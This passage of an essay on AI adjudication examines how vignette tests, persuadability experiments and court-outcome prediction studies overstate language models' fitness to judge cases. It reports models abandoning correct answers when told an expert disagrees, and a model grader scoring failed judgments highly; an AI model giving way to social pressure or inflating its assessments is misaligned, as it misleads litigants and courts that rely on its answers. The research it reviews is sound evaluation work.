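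The study is weak evidence about judging because its questions left out the facts of a particular case. A judge who decides how fast a grocery store should clean up a spill knows how busy the store was and whether anyone had complained. The participants were also laypeople who answered online, so their answers are useful for questions a jury would decide, but we can learn little about judges from them.

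### Tests that sort questions by difficulty

Researchers can find hard legal questions by looking for cases on which experts disagreed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent experts are likely to disagree, and treats a dissent in an appellate court as the sign of one. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used the same sign to build 500 questions from US federal appeals that three-judge panels decided two to one.

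GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 sided with the majority slightly more than 50% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. A judge picked at random from one of those panels would have been in the majority 67% of the time. Because an experienced judge dissented in each case, disagreeing with the majority was not necessarily an error. The models also had only a five-paragraph summary, while the judges had the briefs and the record. Even so, the result is far below the perfect score on the car accident case.

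*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the examination for would-be members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. All three scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but on writing a judgment they scored 37, 30 and 8 out of 100, respectively. Judges said of Claude's answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do better, and a written judgment differs from a multiple-choice test in more than difficulty. Still, anyone who had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have thought the three models about equally good.

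### Why courts see more hard cases than the public does

Clear disputes tend to settle before a judge decides them, for reasons George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out in a 1984 model of litigation. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 and a trial would cost each side $2,000. In a clear case, the plaintiff might put her chance of winning at 90% and the defendant might put it at 85%. After costs, she expects to gain $7,000 from a trial and he expects to lose $10,500, so both would do better to settle for any amount in between.

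In an unclear case, she might put her chance of winning at 80% and he might put it at 30%. She would then settle for no less than $6,000 and he would pay no more than $5,000, so they go to court. Appeals filter the cases again, because a losing party has less reason to pay for an appeal that looks hopeless.

This tendency has many exceptions. Some defendants in debt cases never respond, which makes it easy for the court to rule against them. Prosecutors bring strong cases, and some parties fight clear cases to gain time. A small claims court may therefore hear mostly routine cases and a supreme court almost none. A model's score on one court's cases can be a poor guide to its score on another's, even if it handles each type of case equally well in both.

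Suppose a model is right in 98% of routine cases and 65% of hard ones. If *h* is the share of hard cases, the model's overall accuracy is 0.98 × (1 − *h*) + 0.65 × *h* = 0.98 − 0.33*h*. The table applies this formula to 1,000 cases.

| Hard cases per 1,000 | Errors in routine cases | Errors in hard cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 32 | 95% |
| 300 | 14 | 105 | 88% |
| 500 | 10 | 175 | 82% |
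| 700 | 6 | 245 | 75% |

The model is the same in every row. A vendor that tested it on the first caseload could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a court with the last caseload would get 75%. Even in the first row, where hard cases are only 9% of the work, they produce nearly two thirds of the errors. If a study reports separate scores for routine and hard cases, a court that knows its own mix can calculate its own figure.

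### Delegating only the routine cases

The obvious response is to let the model decide routine cases and leave the hard ones to judges. Coan and Surden see the most potential for models in lower courts with huge caseloads and on relatively straightforward questions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) relays an argument that algorithms do better when prediction is simple and rule-based, and people do better when important facts are missing from the data. Faster routine decisions would help litigants who now wait months for a small sum, and would give judges more time for difficult disputes. The sorting need not be perfect, because a cautious court can send every doubtful case to a judge.

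Hard cases have to be identified before the decision, when nobody has yet dissented. A model's own judgment may be least dependable on borderline material. In *LEXam* (2025), which used models to grade law exams, the models' marks differed more from the human marks where the human graders disagreed more with each other. Even a perfect grader would show some of that gap, because the human marks were less certain in those cases.

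Katz and Zamir's findings suggest one way to find hard cases in advance. A court could run each case through a model twice, instructing it once to follow the law and once to do justice, and send the case to a human judge if the two answers differ. This might catch cases where a clear rule produces an unjust result, but it would not help in a case where a witness is lying.

How well a sorter works depends on the caseload. Suppose it recognizes 80% of hard cases and mistakenly sends 10% of routine ones to a judge. In the court with 90 hard cases per 1,000, the model would decide 837 cases, including 18 hard ones, and get about 97% right. In the court with 700 hard cases, it would decide 410, including 140 hard ones, and get about 87% right. Both accuracy figures are probably too high, because they assume that the model is right in 65% of the hard cases the sorter misses. Those cases look routine,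 so the model is likely to give them the routine answer.

A case can also look routine until someone argues it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this point against Hart in 1958 with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but once someone describes the memorial, it is no longer obvious that the rule forbids it. The tenant who files on day 31 appears to have a hopeless claim, but she may have a good one if her lawyer shows that the landlord gave her a false date. A tenant without a lawyer may not know that the false date matters, and the software would then have no basis in the file for referring her case to a judge.

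Letting the parties argue that their case is hard creates a different problem, because models can change their answers in response to bad arguments. Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. Both models reversed their answers every time they were given standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could have made.

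Later models also change their answers when someone disagrees, though less often. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how accuracy changes when a model answers a question, learns that an expert disagrees, and answers again. Accuracy on law questions fell from 86% to 77% across five models, and from 89% to 84% across four others that included GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The first five models also lost accuracy on questions the researchers had rated high-confidence, across law, medicine and science. Of the answers they changed on those questions, 71% went from right to wrong.

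A landlord who wants delay could make a simple case look hard to a sorter that gives way like this, but a sorter that ignored argument would miss the tenant with the false date. Judges face the same problem, but they can question both sides before deciding how difficult a case is. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* warns that the efficiency of AI adjudication could gradually encourage courts to prefer standardized decisions to discretionary moral judgment. Courts could then come to treat more cases as routine without anyone deciding that they should.

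A court that uses a model to separate routine cases from hard ones could estimate how many hard cases the model misses by giving a random sample of the cases marked routine to judges who have not seen its answers. The court would also have to give each side in those cases a lawyer, because a judge who reads the same file without hearing arguments may miss the same issues.

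## Short summaries compared with full case records

Whoever writes a vignette has already decided part of the case by choosing which facts are true, which of them matter, what the parties still dispute and which legal authorities are relevant. In a real lawsuit, the lawyers and the judge do that work, and it can take up most of the case.

### From an accident file to a single page

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist at a junction and she sues the delivery company. After a year the file runs to 600 pages. It holds a police report, sworn testimony from three people, medical bills, photographs and several motions, which are requests for a ruling on some point before or during the trial. A researcher who needs a short test case writes this:

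*A delivery driver ran a red light and struck a cyclist, who was not wearing a helmet. She injured her back, and her treatment cost $48,000. In this state, failure to wear a helmet does not reduce damages. How much does the company owe for her treatment?*

The answer is $48,000. The table compares the vignette with the file.

| In the vignette | In the file | What the researcher decided |
|---|---|---|
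| The driver ran a red light | The driver and the cyclist each claim to have had a green light, and a shop worker looked up only when she heard the brakes | Whom to believe |
| No police report | The report blames the driver, but the officer arrived later and relied on a bystander whom nobody can now find | That the report does not matter |
| The crash injured her back | A clinic note from two years earlier mentions back pain | That the crash caused the whole injury |
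| No camera footage | The company deleted the van's footage, and the cyclist wants the jury to hold that against it | That the deletion is not an issue |
| No dates | She first sued the wrong company and named the right one after the deadline | That the claim is in time |
| A missing helmet does not reduce damages | Two appeals courts in the state disagree about this | Which authority to follow |

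Several of these decisions could change the result. The company might owe nothing if the driver had the green light or the claim came too late, and it would owe less if some of the treatment was for an old injury. The model only has to take the last and easiest step, reading off a figure and ignoring the helmet. It is reasonable for the researcher to settle the facts beforehand, because otherwise there would be no answer key.

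### Hearing both sides

Many vignettes also leave out lawyers' arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* included them for 15 appeals on which the real judges had split. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge configurations, which differed in the model or in how much it reasoned before answering, then decided who should win. Each received a summary of the facts, the central legal question and one argument per side. The summaries came from the courts' finished opinions, so the model judges never saw the case records.

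The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so the merits should even out over many trials. If the judge ignored the quality of the argument, each advocate would then win half the time. Persuadability is how far an advocate's win rate is from half. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, it equals |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. For example, 75 wins to 25 gives 50/200, or 0.25.

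Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. That range was narrower, between 66% and 79%, for the large commercial models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

A low persuadability score can also mean that a model isn't weighing the arguments at all. GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, had the lowest average score of the 20. But it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared.

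For the other judges, the swap changed between 11% and 38% of decisions. Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw no arguments. At that rate, two runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). The swap changed 18% of its decisions, so the order probably caused most of those changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 90% of the time, so ordinary variation could explain all of the changes in its decisions (11%).

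The judges' decisions depended partly on legal substance. The researchers had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave one of the two the real lawyers' arguments. The one with those arguments won more often in all eight pairings, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only the highest rate was statistically significant on its own, but winning more often in all eight is unlikely to be luck.

Showing a model its earlier decision can also affect how it responds to an argument. In a separate test, models decided a case without any argument, then read one for the side they had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when the prompt contained only the case and the argument, but 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when it saw its earlier decision. If a court sent out a model's draft ruling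 and let the losing side respond, the model would see its earlier decision alongside the response, so the court would need to know how that affects the model it uses.

A good argument ought to move a good judge, and the researchers tested no human judges for comparison, so these results don't show that models are too easily persuaded. Experts also disagree about which arguments are good. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments chose the same winner in only 100. Even so, a model that answers a vignette correctly may answer differently once two lawyers of unequal skill have argued the case, and in many small disputes only one side has a lawyer.

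### Finding the issue and the law

A model has to write something longer to show whether it can identify the question that decides a case. The written part of the Polish National Board of Appeal exam asks for a full judgment. The models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* received the same scenario as the human candidates. The candidates relied on what they knew, while the models also had a search system that supplied past rulings and commentary on the statute.

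An exam scenario contains more than a typical vignette, but the examiners have already done much of the work of sorting the facts. The researchers note that the scenario marks relevant details clearly and often omits irrelevant ones, whereas a real case spreads the same information across a collection of documents. If the scenario did not mention whether a representative had attached his authorization, for example, their software treated it as attached.

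The researchers report that the models averaged 72% on factual correctness and less than 40% on legal reasoning, but do not explain how they calculated either figure. The first figure fits poorly with the examiners' marks, which gave the three models 8, 5 and 4 points out of 30 for analysis of the facts. The difference may arise because restating facts that someone else has established is much easier than working out what follows from them. The examiners found the facts in Claude's judgment generally accurate but largely copied from the scenario.

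All three models scored zero on the use of legal provisions, which was also worth 30 points. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 confused the content of a company's bid with the documents supporting it, and the examiners thought it had invented a problem. According to the answer key, the contracting authority should have asked the bidder to correct an incomplete document. A vignette that ended by asking whether the authority had to do so would have prevented GPT-4.1's mistake.

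The experiment covered a single case, the examiners knew that machines had written the judgments, and the models date from 2025. The search system also contributed to the errors, because it could supply provisions from unrelated statutes that used similar words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the best current models would do, but better evidence that a model can write a professional-looking judgment about the wrong question.

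Appeals give a model a different kind of head start, because the trial court has already found the facts and set out the dispute. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the judgments on appeal. Models received the trial judgment and any new facts, but not the exhibits or the appellant's written grounds, and had to draft the appeal judgment. Another model had taken the new facts from the appeal judgment itself, so they were facts the appeals court had thought worth mentioning.

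Even with that help, the best system matched the real court's decision to uphold or reverse the trial judgment in only 67% of cases. Half the judgments in the test set had been upheld and half reversed, so guessing would score 50%. The system divided the work among four copies of the Chinese model Qwen3, which identified the issues, searched for the law, predicted the outcome and wrote the judgment. One copy working alone scored 61%. When the researchers used a smaller Qwen3 model and removed the copy that identifies the issues, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance with 1,000 test cases.

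The balanced test set makes the result look more useful than it would be in court, because appeals courts reversed only 10.7% of the judgments in the full collection. If the best system were equally accurate on reversed and upheld judgments, then in 1,000 ordinary appeals it would correctly reverse about 72 of 107 judgments. It would also reverse about 293 that the court upheld, so about four in five of its reversals would contradict the court.

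A model marked the drafts and gave them about 2.5 out of 5. Such marks can be badly wrong. In the Polish study, GPT-4o gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to the three judgments that the examiners failed. Yang and colleagues' marks deserve more trust because they had four legal experts check 50 cases and found a strong correlation with the model's marks. The correlation shows that the model and the experts ranked the drafts similarly, but both could still be too generous or too harsh.

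### Complete briefs and long files

The briefs in a US Supreme Court case are the parties' written arguments, and they cover the facts, earlier rulings and legal authorities at length. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky describes giving Claude 3 Opus the briefs from every case the Court had decided after full argument so far that term. He concluded that Claude "consistently decides cases correctly" and could already serve as a justice.

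That was his own assessment, and he is only one reader, though an expert. A formal score would have needed something to compare the decisions with, and the Court's own result is a questionable answer key when the justices disagree. The trial is better evidence that a 2024 model could turn long, technical briefs into a decision that an experienced Supreme Court lawyer found convincing.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes his next well-known experiment, in July 2025, which tested advocacy instead. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a Supreme Court case he had argued himself, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. Many answers sounded plausible, but Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. A judge who misses the point of a lawyer's answer would have a similar problem, but he did not ask Claude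 to decide anything.

By the time a case reaches the Supreme Court, lower courts have usually settled the facts, and specialist lawyers have narrowed the dispute to one or two legal questions. The briefs are therefore more like a very long vignette written by two opposing lawyers than a raw case file. They are a demanding test of legal argument, but they would show little about how a model would handle the cyclist's 600 pages, where nobody has yet decided who had the green light.

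A full case file may be too long for a model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Several current models accept about a million tokens, or thousands of pages, which is enough for most case files. With a smaller window, the software has to cut the file or search it for passages that seem relevant. Yang and colleagues cut any input that was too long for the model, even though the average trial judgment in their collection had only about 5,000 Chinese characters. The Polish system divided its legal sources into passages of at most 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, and searched those.

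Both methods can miss the document that matters. In the cyclist's file, the old clinic note might be one line on page 412. Software that searched for passages about the collision would not find it, because the note was written two years before the collision.

Even when the whole file fits in a model's context window, the model may overlook something in it. None of these tests measured how often that happens, because none gave a model the same dispute at several lengths. A researcher could measure it by placing the clinic note in files of 20, 200 and 2,000 pages and checking whether the model still accounts for it in the award. The extra pages would have to be realistic, since a note about back pain is easy to spot among unrelated documents.

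### Why researchers still use vignettes

Most of these experiments would be impossible with full case files. To test whether sympathy affects a decision, a researcher has to change how sympathetic someone appears and leave everything else alone. The researcher can do this in a one-page summary by rewriting a sentence, but in a 600-page file they would have to change the person's testimony, letters and perhaps photographs. Any of those changes could also affect whether the judge believes that person's account.

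Vignettes also allow many people to decide the same case, whereas a real trial usually produces one decision by one judge. The 61 federal judges in the choice-of-law experiment had 50 minutes each, or about 51 hours in total. If each had needed three days to read a full file, the total would have been 183 working days, and few judges would have volunteered. Legal scholars used short cases to study human judges long before they used them to test models, and giving both the same case is fairer than comparing a model's decision on a vignette with a judge's decision at trial.

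This defense works well for conclusions about causes, although an effect may be larger or smaller in court, where the judge sees more of the law and the person. It does not work for claims about how often a judge or a model would decide a whole case correctly.

We also don't know whether the short format favors the model. Judges reading a vignette lose an advantage they have in court, where they can ask a witness to explain a contradiction. But a judge with 40 other cases may skim a long file, while a model with a large enough context window can process every page in minutes. A comparison on full files could reverse the model's lead or increase it.

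### Which delegated tasks resemble a vignette

Some real disputes arrive in almost the same form as a vignette. Two companies may agree on the facts and ask a court only what a clause in their contract means. An appeal may raise a single point of law, and some arbitrators decide on documents alone. In these cases the parties have made the choices that a researcher makes when writing a vignette, and each side had a chance to object. Results from vignettes apply best to such disputes, provided the test cases are about as difficult as the real ones.

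Checks on deadlines, fees and signatures also resemble a vignette. The Polish researchers tested these separately on 101 prepared cases, drawn largely from the board's past decisions, and GPT-4.1 extracted the required details correctly about 98% of the time. That result is less impressive for some items, such as timeliness, where only about 4% of the appeals were late and a program that called every appeal timely would be right about 96% of the time. The researchers expect to save a lot of time but still want a person to review the results.

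Other tasks are less like vignettes than they seem. A party who asks for summary judgment argues that the judge can decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The judge must first check whether that is true, and a one-page summary can leave out a dispute. The unemployment claims in Nevada's plan come with a hearing transcript, which may contain two conflicting accounts of why someone lost a job.

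Small claims cases can be even less like a vignette, although the sums are low and the law is often simple. The parties may have no lawyers and bring screenshots, receipts and a long story in which nobody has separated the legal issues from the grievances. A Supreme Court appeal involves much harder law, but the lawyers and lower courts have prepared it far more thoroughly. Custody disputes and contested criminal trials have both difficulties, because the judge must assess live witnesses and then apply a standard that depends on the details.

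Letting a model summarize a file therefore delegates more judgment than it appears to. Courts that forbid models from deciding cases may still let them summarize the documents for a judge. A model that reduced the cyclist's file to one page would make every choice in the right-hand column of the table. A judge who read only that page could award $48,000 without knowing about the clinic note or the missed deadline.

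## Predicting what courts decided

Researchers can test a model on real disputes instead of invented ones by asking it to predict the outcomes of cases that courts have already decided. This task is called judgment prediction. The score is the share of cases in which the model names the court's decision, but people often read it as the share in which the model reaches the outcome the law required.

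The car accident experiment shows how much predicting judges' decisions can differ from matching the answer key. Of the 61 federal judges, 32 (52%) chose the law that was correct according to the key. GPT-5 always matched the key, so it would have predicted only those 32 decisions. A program that predicted all 61 decisions would have matched the key only 32 times.

### Holmes's bad man and the judge

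Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, gave the classic account of law as prediction in his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*. He asked readers to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for morality but wants to know when a court will punish him or make him pay. Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". In his view, lawyers study old reports and statutes to help them predict what courts will do.

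This describes a client's position well but doesn't help a judge. Suppose the judge in the tenant's deposit case is 90% sure she will rule for the tenant. She has learned something about herself but has not found a reason to rule that way. If the landlord asks why he lost, she cannot answer that she had expected him to lose. H. L. A. Hart made the general point that people inside a legal system use its rules to guide and justify what they do, and an outsider's forecast leaves out this use of rules.

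Judges sometimes predict what other judges would decide. When a federal court applies Wyoming law to a point the Wyoming Supreme Court has never decided, it tries to predict how that court would rule. But the Wyoming Supreme Court cannot settle the point the same way, because it would be predicting its own decision.

### From six variables to language models

Political scientists began looking for patterns in the votes of US Supreme Court justices in the 1940s. *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein 2004) describes the best-known early contest between a statistical model and legal experts, in which two political scientists and two legal academics set out to use both to forecast every case argued in the 2002–3 term. The model used six variables, such as the type of party appealing and whether the lower court's decision leaned left or right, and had no access to the legal arguments.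 *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) reports that the model predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly, while the experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, got 59% right.

Two later projects set the pattern for much of the research that followed. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used software to sort European Court of Human Rights cases by the words and phrases in the published judgments. *DRAssist* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 75% for later work of this kind on the same court. Daniel Katz, Bommarito and Blackman covered almost two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016). They correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of the justices' votes.

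An algorithm may score highly without considering the law. *DRAssist* also describes one that ignored the contents of the cases and correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from past votes and the other eight justices' votes in the same case. Nobody could use it before a decision, because all nine votes are released together.

Stiglitz built one of the strongest current systems by training Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, on about 14 years of Supreme Court cases. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024, which he had excluded from the training data. For each case, the model received information drawn from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers. He also tested the two older methods on that term. Because the Court mostly takes cases in which it suspects an error,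 he added a rule that always predicts reversal to the comparison.

| Forecaster | Case outcomes correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts reversal | 73% | 65% |
| Method from the 2002–3 contest, slightly adapted | 72% | 68% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's method, using only what was known at oral argument | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model with oral argument | 82% | 74% |
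| Crowd of human forecasters | 76% | about 80% |

The test covered 56 cases, so 82% means 46 correct predictions, five more than the simple rule and about three more than the crowd. Differences that small could easily be luck, and Stiglitz acknowledges this and urges caution about the case-level results. The crowd did better at predicting votes, though its members could read commentary and wait until just before the decision.

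Without the oral argument, the model got 40 cases right, one fewer than the simple rule, so much of its success came from the justices' behavior at the hearing. Stiglitz mentions, for example, that Justice Thomas tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sotomayor is critical of the party defending the lower court's decision. This pattern is useful for forecasting, but a judge could not cite it in an opinion.

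General-purpose models can also predict case outcomes without special training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several such models correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of outcomes for the 2023 term, slightly below the human crowd. The training data for some of those models may have included the outcomes.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. A forecaster who paid more attention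 to the law might have done better in those cases.

The European results look similar. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 recent cases on freedom of expression and asked whether the court had found a violation. The model was right in 17 or 18 of 22 cases, depending on the prompt, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 17.

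Raina and colleagues also had three senior law students rate the model's written reasoning. A prompt that set out the court's four-step test raised the average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the number of correct predictions fell from 18 to 17. Across all the rated answers, the reasoning behind correct predictions scored 4.27 and that behind wrong ones 4.20. The study had so few wrong predictions that it could have missed a modest link between the ratings and correct predictions, but it doesn't support the assumption that a model that predicts well must be reasoning well.

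### Three tasks that share a name

Many studies with "prediction" in the title do not forecast anything. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) distinguish three tasks that researchers often treat as one.

Outcome identification means finding a result that the text already states. If a judgment ends with "the court dismisses the claim", the software only has to locate and interpret that sentence. This can save a lot of work. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues used software to find eviction judgments and record whether the court had ordered the eviction, which researchers had previously done by hand.

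Classifying a finished judgment is harder. The researcher removes the result, and usually the court's reasons, and the software works out the outcome from the rest. This can show which facts or phrases tend to go with which outcomes, but the software still uses a document that wasn't available before the court decided.

Forecasting means predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it. The case can be old, as long as neither the input nor the model's training data includes anything from after the decision. Of the three tasks, only forecasting produces a score that a litigant can use to judge how far to trust a prediction about a pending case.

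*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found that only about 7% did so. Medvedeva's doctoral dissertation, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, likewise found that most available systems could not forecast future decisions. Both findings predate the newest systems. Stiglitz's test comes much closer to a true forecast, because he trained his model on earlier terms and used documents from before each decision.

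### How a court's account of the facts gives away the result

Researchers often give a model the facts section of a published judgment. This section may not be neutral, because a court normally finalizes it once it knows how it will decide, and the result can affect what the court includes and how it words it.

Suppose a reporter accuses a mayor of misusing public money, a national court fines her, and she complains to the European Court of Human Rights. The file contains two leaked invoices, the mayor's denial, a phone log showing one unanswered call to his office, a fine of €8,000 and the reporter's monthly salary of €1,600. If the judges decide that the fine violated her freedom of expression, the facts section might read:

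*The applicant, a journalist, reported on the mayor's use of public funds on the basis of two invoices. The court fined her €8,000, five times her monthly salary.*

If they decide that the fine was justified, it might read:

*The applicant accused the mayor of dishonesty. She had made one attempt to contact him before publication. The court found the accusation unproven and fined her €8,000.*

Both versions are accurate, and the drafter need not be trying to persuade anyone. If the court reasons that the fine was too heavy for her income, the judgment has to state her income, and if it reasons that she was careless, the judgment has to mention the phone call. The choice between "reported on" and "accused" then adds to the difference between the versions.

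These clues remain after a researcher cuts the reasons and the result from a judgment. Software trained on thousands of such texts can learn that courts usually find a violation in judgments that mention a salary. It will then score well on other finished judgments without weighing the reporter's freedom against the mayor's reputation. But before the decision, the reporter's lawyer has only the file, which contains both the salary and the phone log, so the software's shortcut no longer works.

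Raina and colleagues acknowledge that their model received the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties". They also gave it the list of precedents that the court had cited in its reasons, so that it would not have to search for them. A list full of cases about excessive fines would suggest what the court thought the dispute was about. Yet GPT-5.4 beat the simple rule by one case at most, so these clues do not guarantee a high score. Software trained on many judgments from the same court might use the clues better than a model without that training.

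Facts sections can also omit information a forecaster needs. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 suggested that the authorities had lacked a proper legal basis for withholding the material. The court accepted that they had one, partly because neither side disputed it. The model did not have the parties' submissions, which showed that this point was undisputed.

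The Chinese appeals that Yang and colleagues used have a similar problem, because the new facts came from the appeal judgment itself. When the judgment contained no new facts, that part of the input was empty, which may have been a clue that the appeals court had upheld the first decision.

The solution is to use only documents dated before the decision, such as the application, the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the hearing transcript. For many cases, the European court publishes a summary of the complaint that it prepares when it asks the government to respond. Stiglitz even excluded the date on which the Supreme Court announced each decision, because a long delay can suggest that the justices disagree.

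The surest safeguard is to publish the forecast before the court rules. An article in the National Law Review published forecasts for *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location data. Three commercial legal AI products received the same case materials after the oral argument, and all three predicted reversal. Two expected a vote of 5 to 4, and the third expected 7 to 2. One case cannot establish an accuracy rate, but repeating the procedure over a whole term could.

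Researchers could test one model twice on the same cases, first with the documents from before the decision and then with the facts section from the judgment. The difference between the scores would roughly measure how much of the model's apparent skill came from reading an account the court wrote with the result in mind.

### What a perfect predictor would justify

A program that always correctly predicted what a court would do would be a very good basis for settlement advice. In the earlier example of a $10,000 claim, the parties went to trial because they disagreed about the plaintiff's chance of winning. If both had known the result, they could have settled on that basis and saved the cost of the trial. The program would be just as useful for this purpose if the court was wrong. A lawyer who warns a tenant that the local judge rarely believes tenants is giving her useful advice even if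 the judge is prejudiced.

Forecasts are uncertain, so parties who use them to settle also need the stated probabilities to be accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Stiglitz's model was off by about six percentage points on average when it predicted votes. An error of that size in the chance of winning a $10,000 claim would change the claim's expected value by about $600, which is small compared with the cost of many trials.

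Prediction could also help find decisions that differ from what most judges would have done. If a program predicts that 95 out of 100 judges would return the deposit and this judge refuses, an appeals court has a reason to look more closely. The program has to leave out the judge's identity, because one that perfectly predicted each judge would also predict her peculiarities, and none of her decisions would look unusual. A researcher could still use a program that includes the judge's identity to test how much depends on the judge, by entering the same case under a different judge's name and seeing whether the prediction changed.

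None of this justifies letting the program decide. If the judges in one county reject 30% of good claims from tenants without lawyers, a program that predicts their decisions with 100% accuracy would reject the same claims. An imperfect predictor might be a better judge in one respect, because a model that learns the usual result can avoid one judge's occasional errors, but it would still repeat any error that most of the judges share.

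Predicting what a court will decide also does not establish when it should abandon a precedent. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, despite an 1896 decision that had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Stiglitz thinks that a model trained on the earlier cases would probably have predicted defeat for the families who sued. Even their lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, doubted that he had a majority. A perfect predictor would have predicted the change, but only because the justices were going to make it, so if the predictor had replaced them, there would have been no new decision for it to predict.

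The program's forecasts could also become self-fulfilling. Chief Justice John Roberts, whom Stiglitz quotes, worried in March 2026 that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges give in to that pressure, the agreement rate will rise even though the program has not improved. Litigants may also help the forecasts come true, because if everyone with a weak claim under existing law settles, courts get fewer chances to reconsider that law or explain how it applies to new situations.

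The best reply is that consistency with past decisions is itself a legal value. A tenant whose case matches one that another tenant won last month has a strong claim to the same result. People sign leases and run businesses expecting courts to keep deciding cases as they have. Hart, Lon Fuller and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz all thought that people must be able to know the law in advance if it is to guide their conduct. On this view, a machine that follows past decisions does much of what we ask judges to do, and departures from precedent should be rare and left to the highest courts.

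This is a good argument for consistency, but a predictor may be accurate for other reasons. Stiglitz's model did best on cases decided in June, when the Supreme Court issues many of its most controversial rulings. It predicted 90% of those outcomes, compared with 67% in the three months before. He attributes this to the June cases, which tend to divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. A model that has learned which justices vote together may not be following precedent, which means applying the legal reasons for an earlier decision to a new case.

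The reply is therefore strongest where past decisions agree, the reasons for them still apply, and nobody suspects a shared bias, as may be the case with undisputed deadlines. The reply is weaker for questions like which witnesses to believe, because a long record of consistent decisions could reflect good judgment or a habit of distrusting certain kinds of people.

### Asking a model to predict the judge

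The distinction also matters when wording a prompt. Katz and Zamir found that instructions like "How would a judge decide this case?" made their models somewhat less formalist than instructions like "Decide this case."

The models' answers moved only part of the way toward those of the judges and other legal professionals in the same experiments, and the models remained far more rigid than people. This suggests that they did not predict judges accurately. This may be because models learn about judges largely from published opinions, which usually present the result as required by law and, like those in the war crimes appeal, can leave out what influenced the judge.

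The models that Stillwell and Harrington tested made a different mistake. They predicted political division in cases that the Supreme Court decided on technical legal grounds. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and very different cases. Together they suggest that a model may predict from a stereotype of the court, in which judges apply rules strictly in ordinary disputes and act politically in famous ones.

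A court that adopted the prediction prompt because it produced more humane answers would be relying on that stereotype. A court that wants the model to consider hardship can say so in the prompt and name the legal ground, such as a power to excuse late filings for good cause. The parties could then argue about whether that ground applies, which they could not do with a model's guess about what an unnamed judge would have felt.

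## Published opinions in the training data

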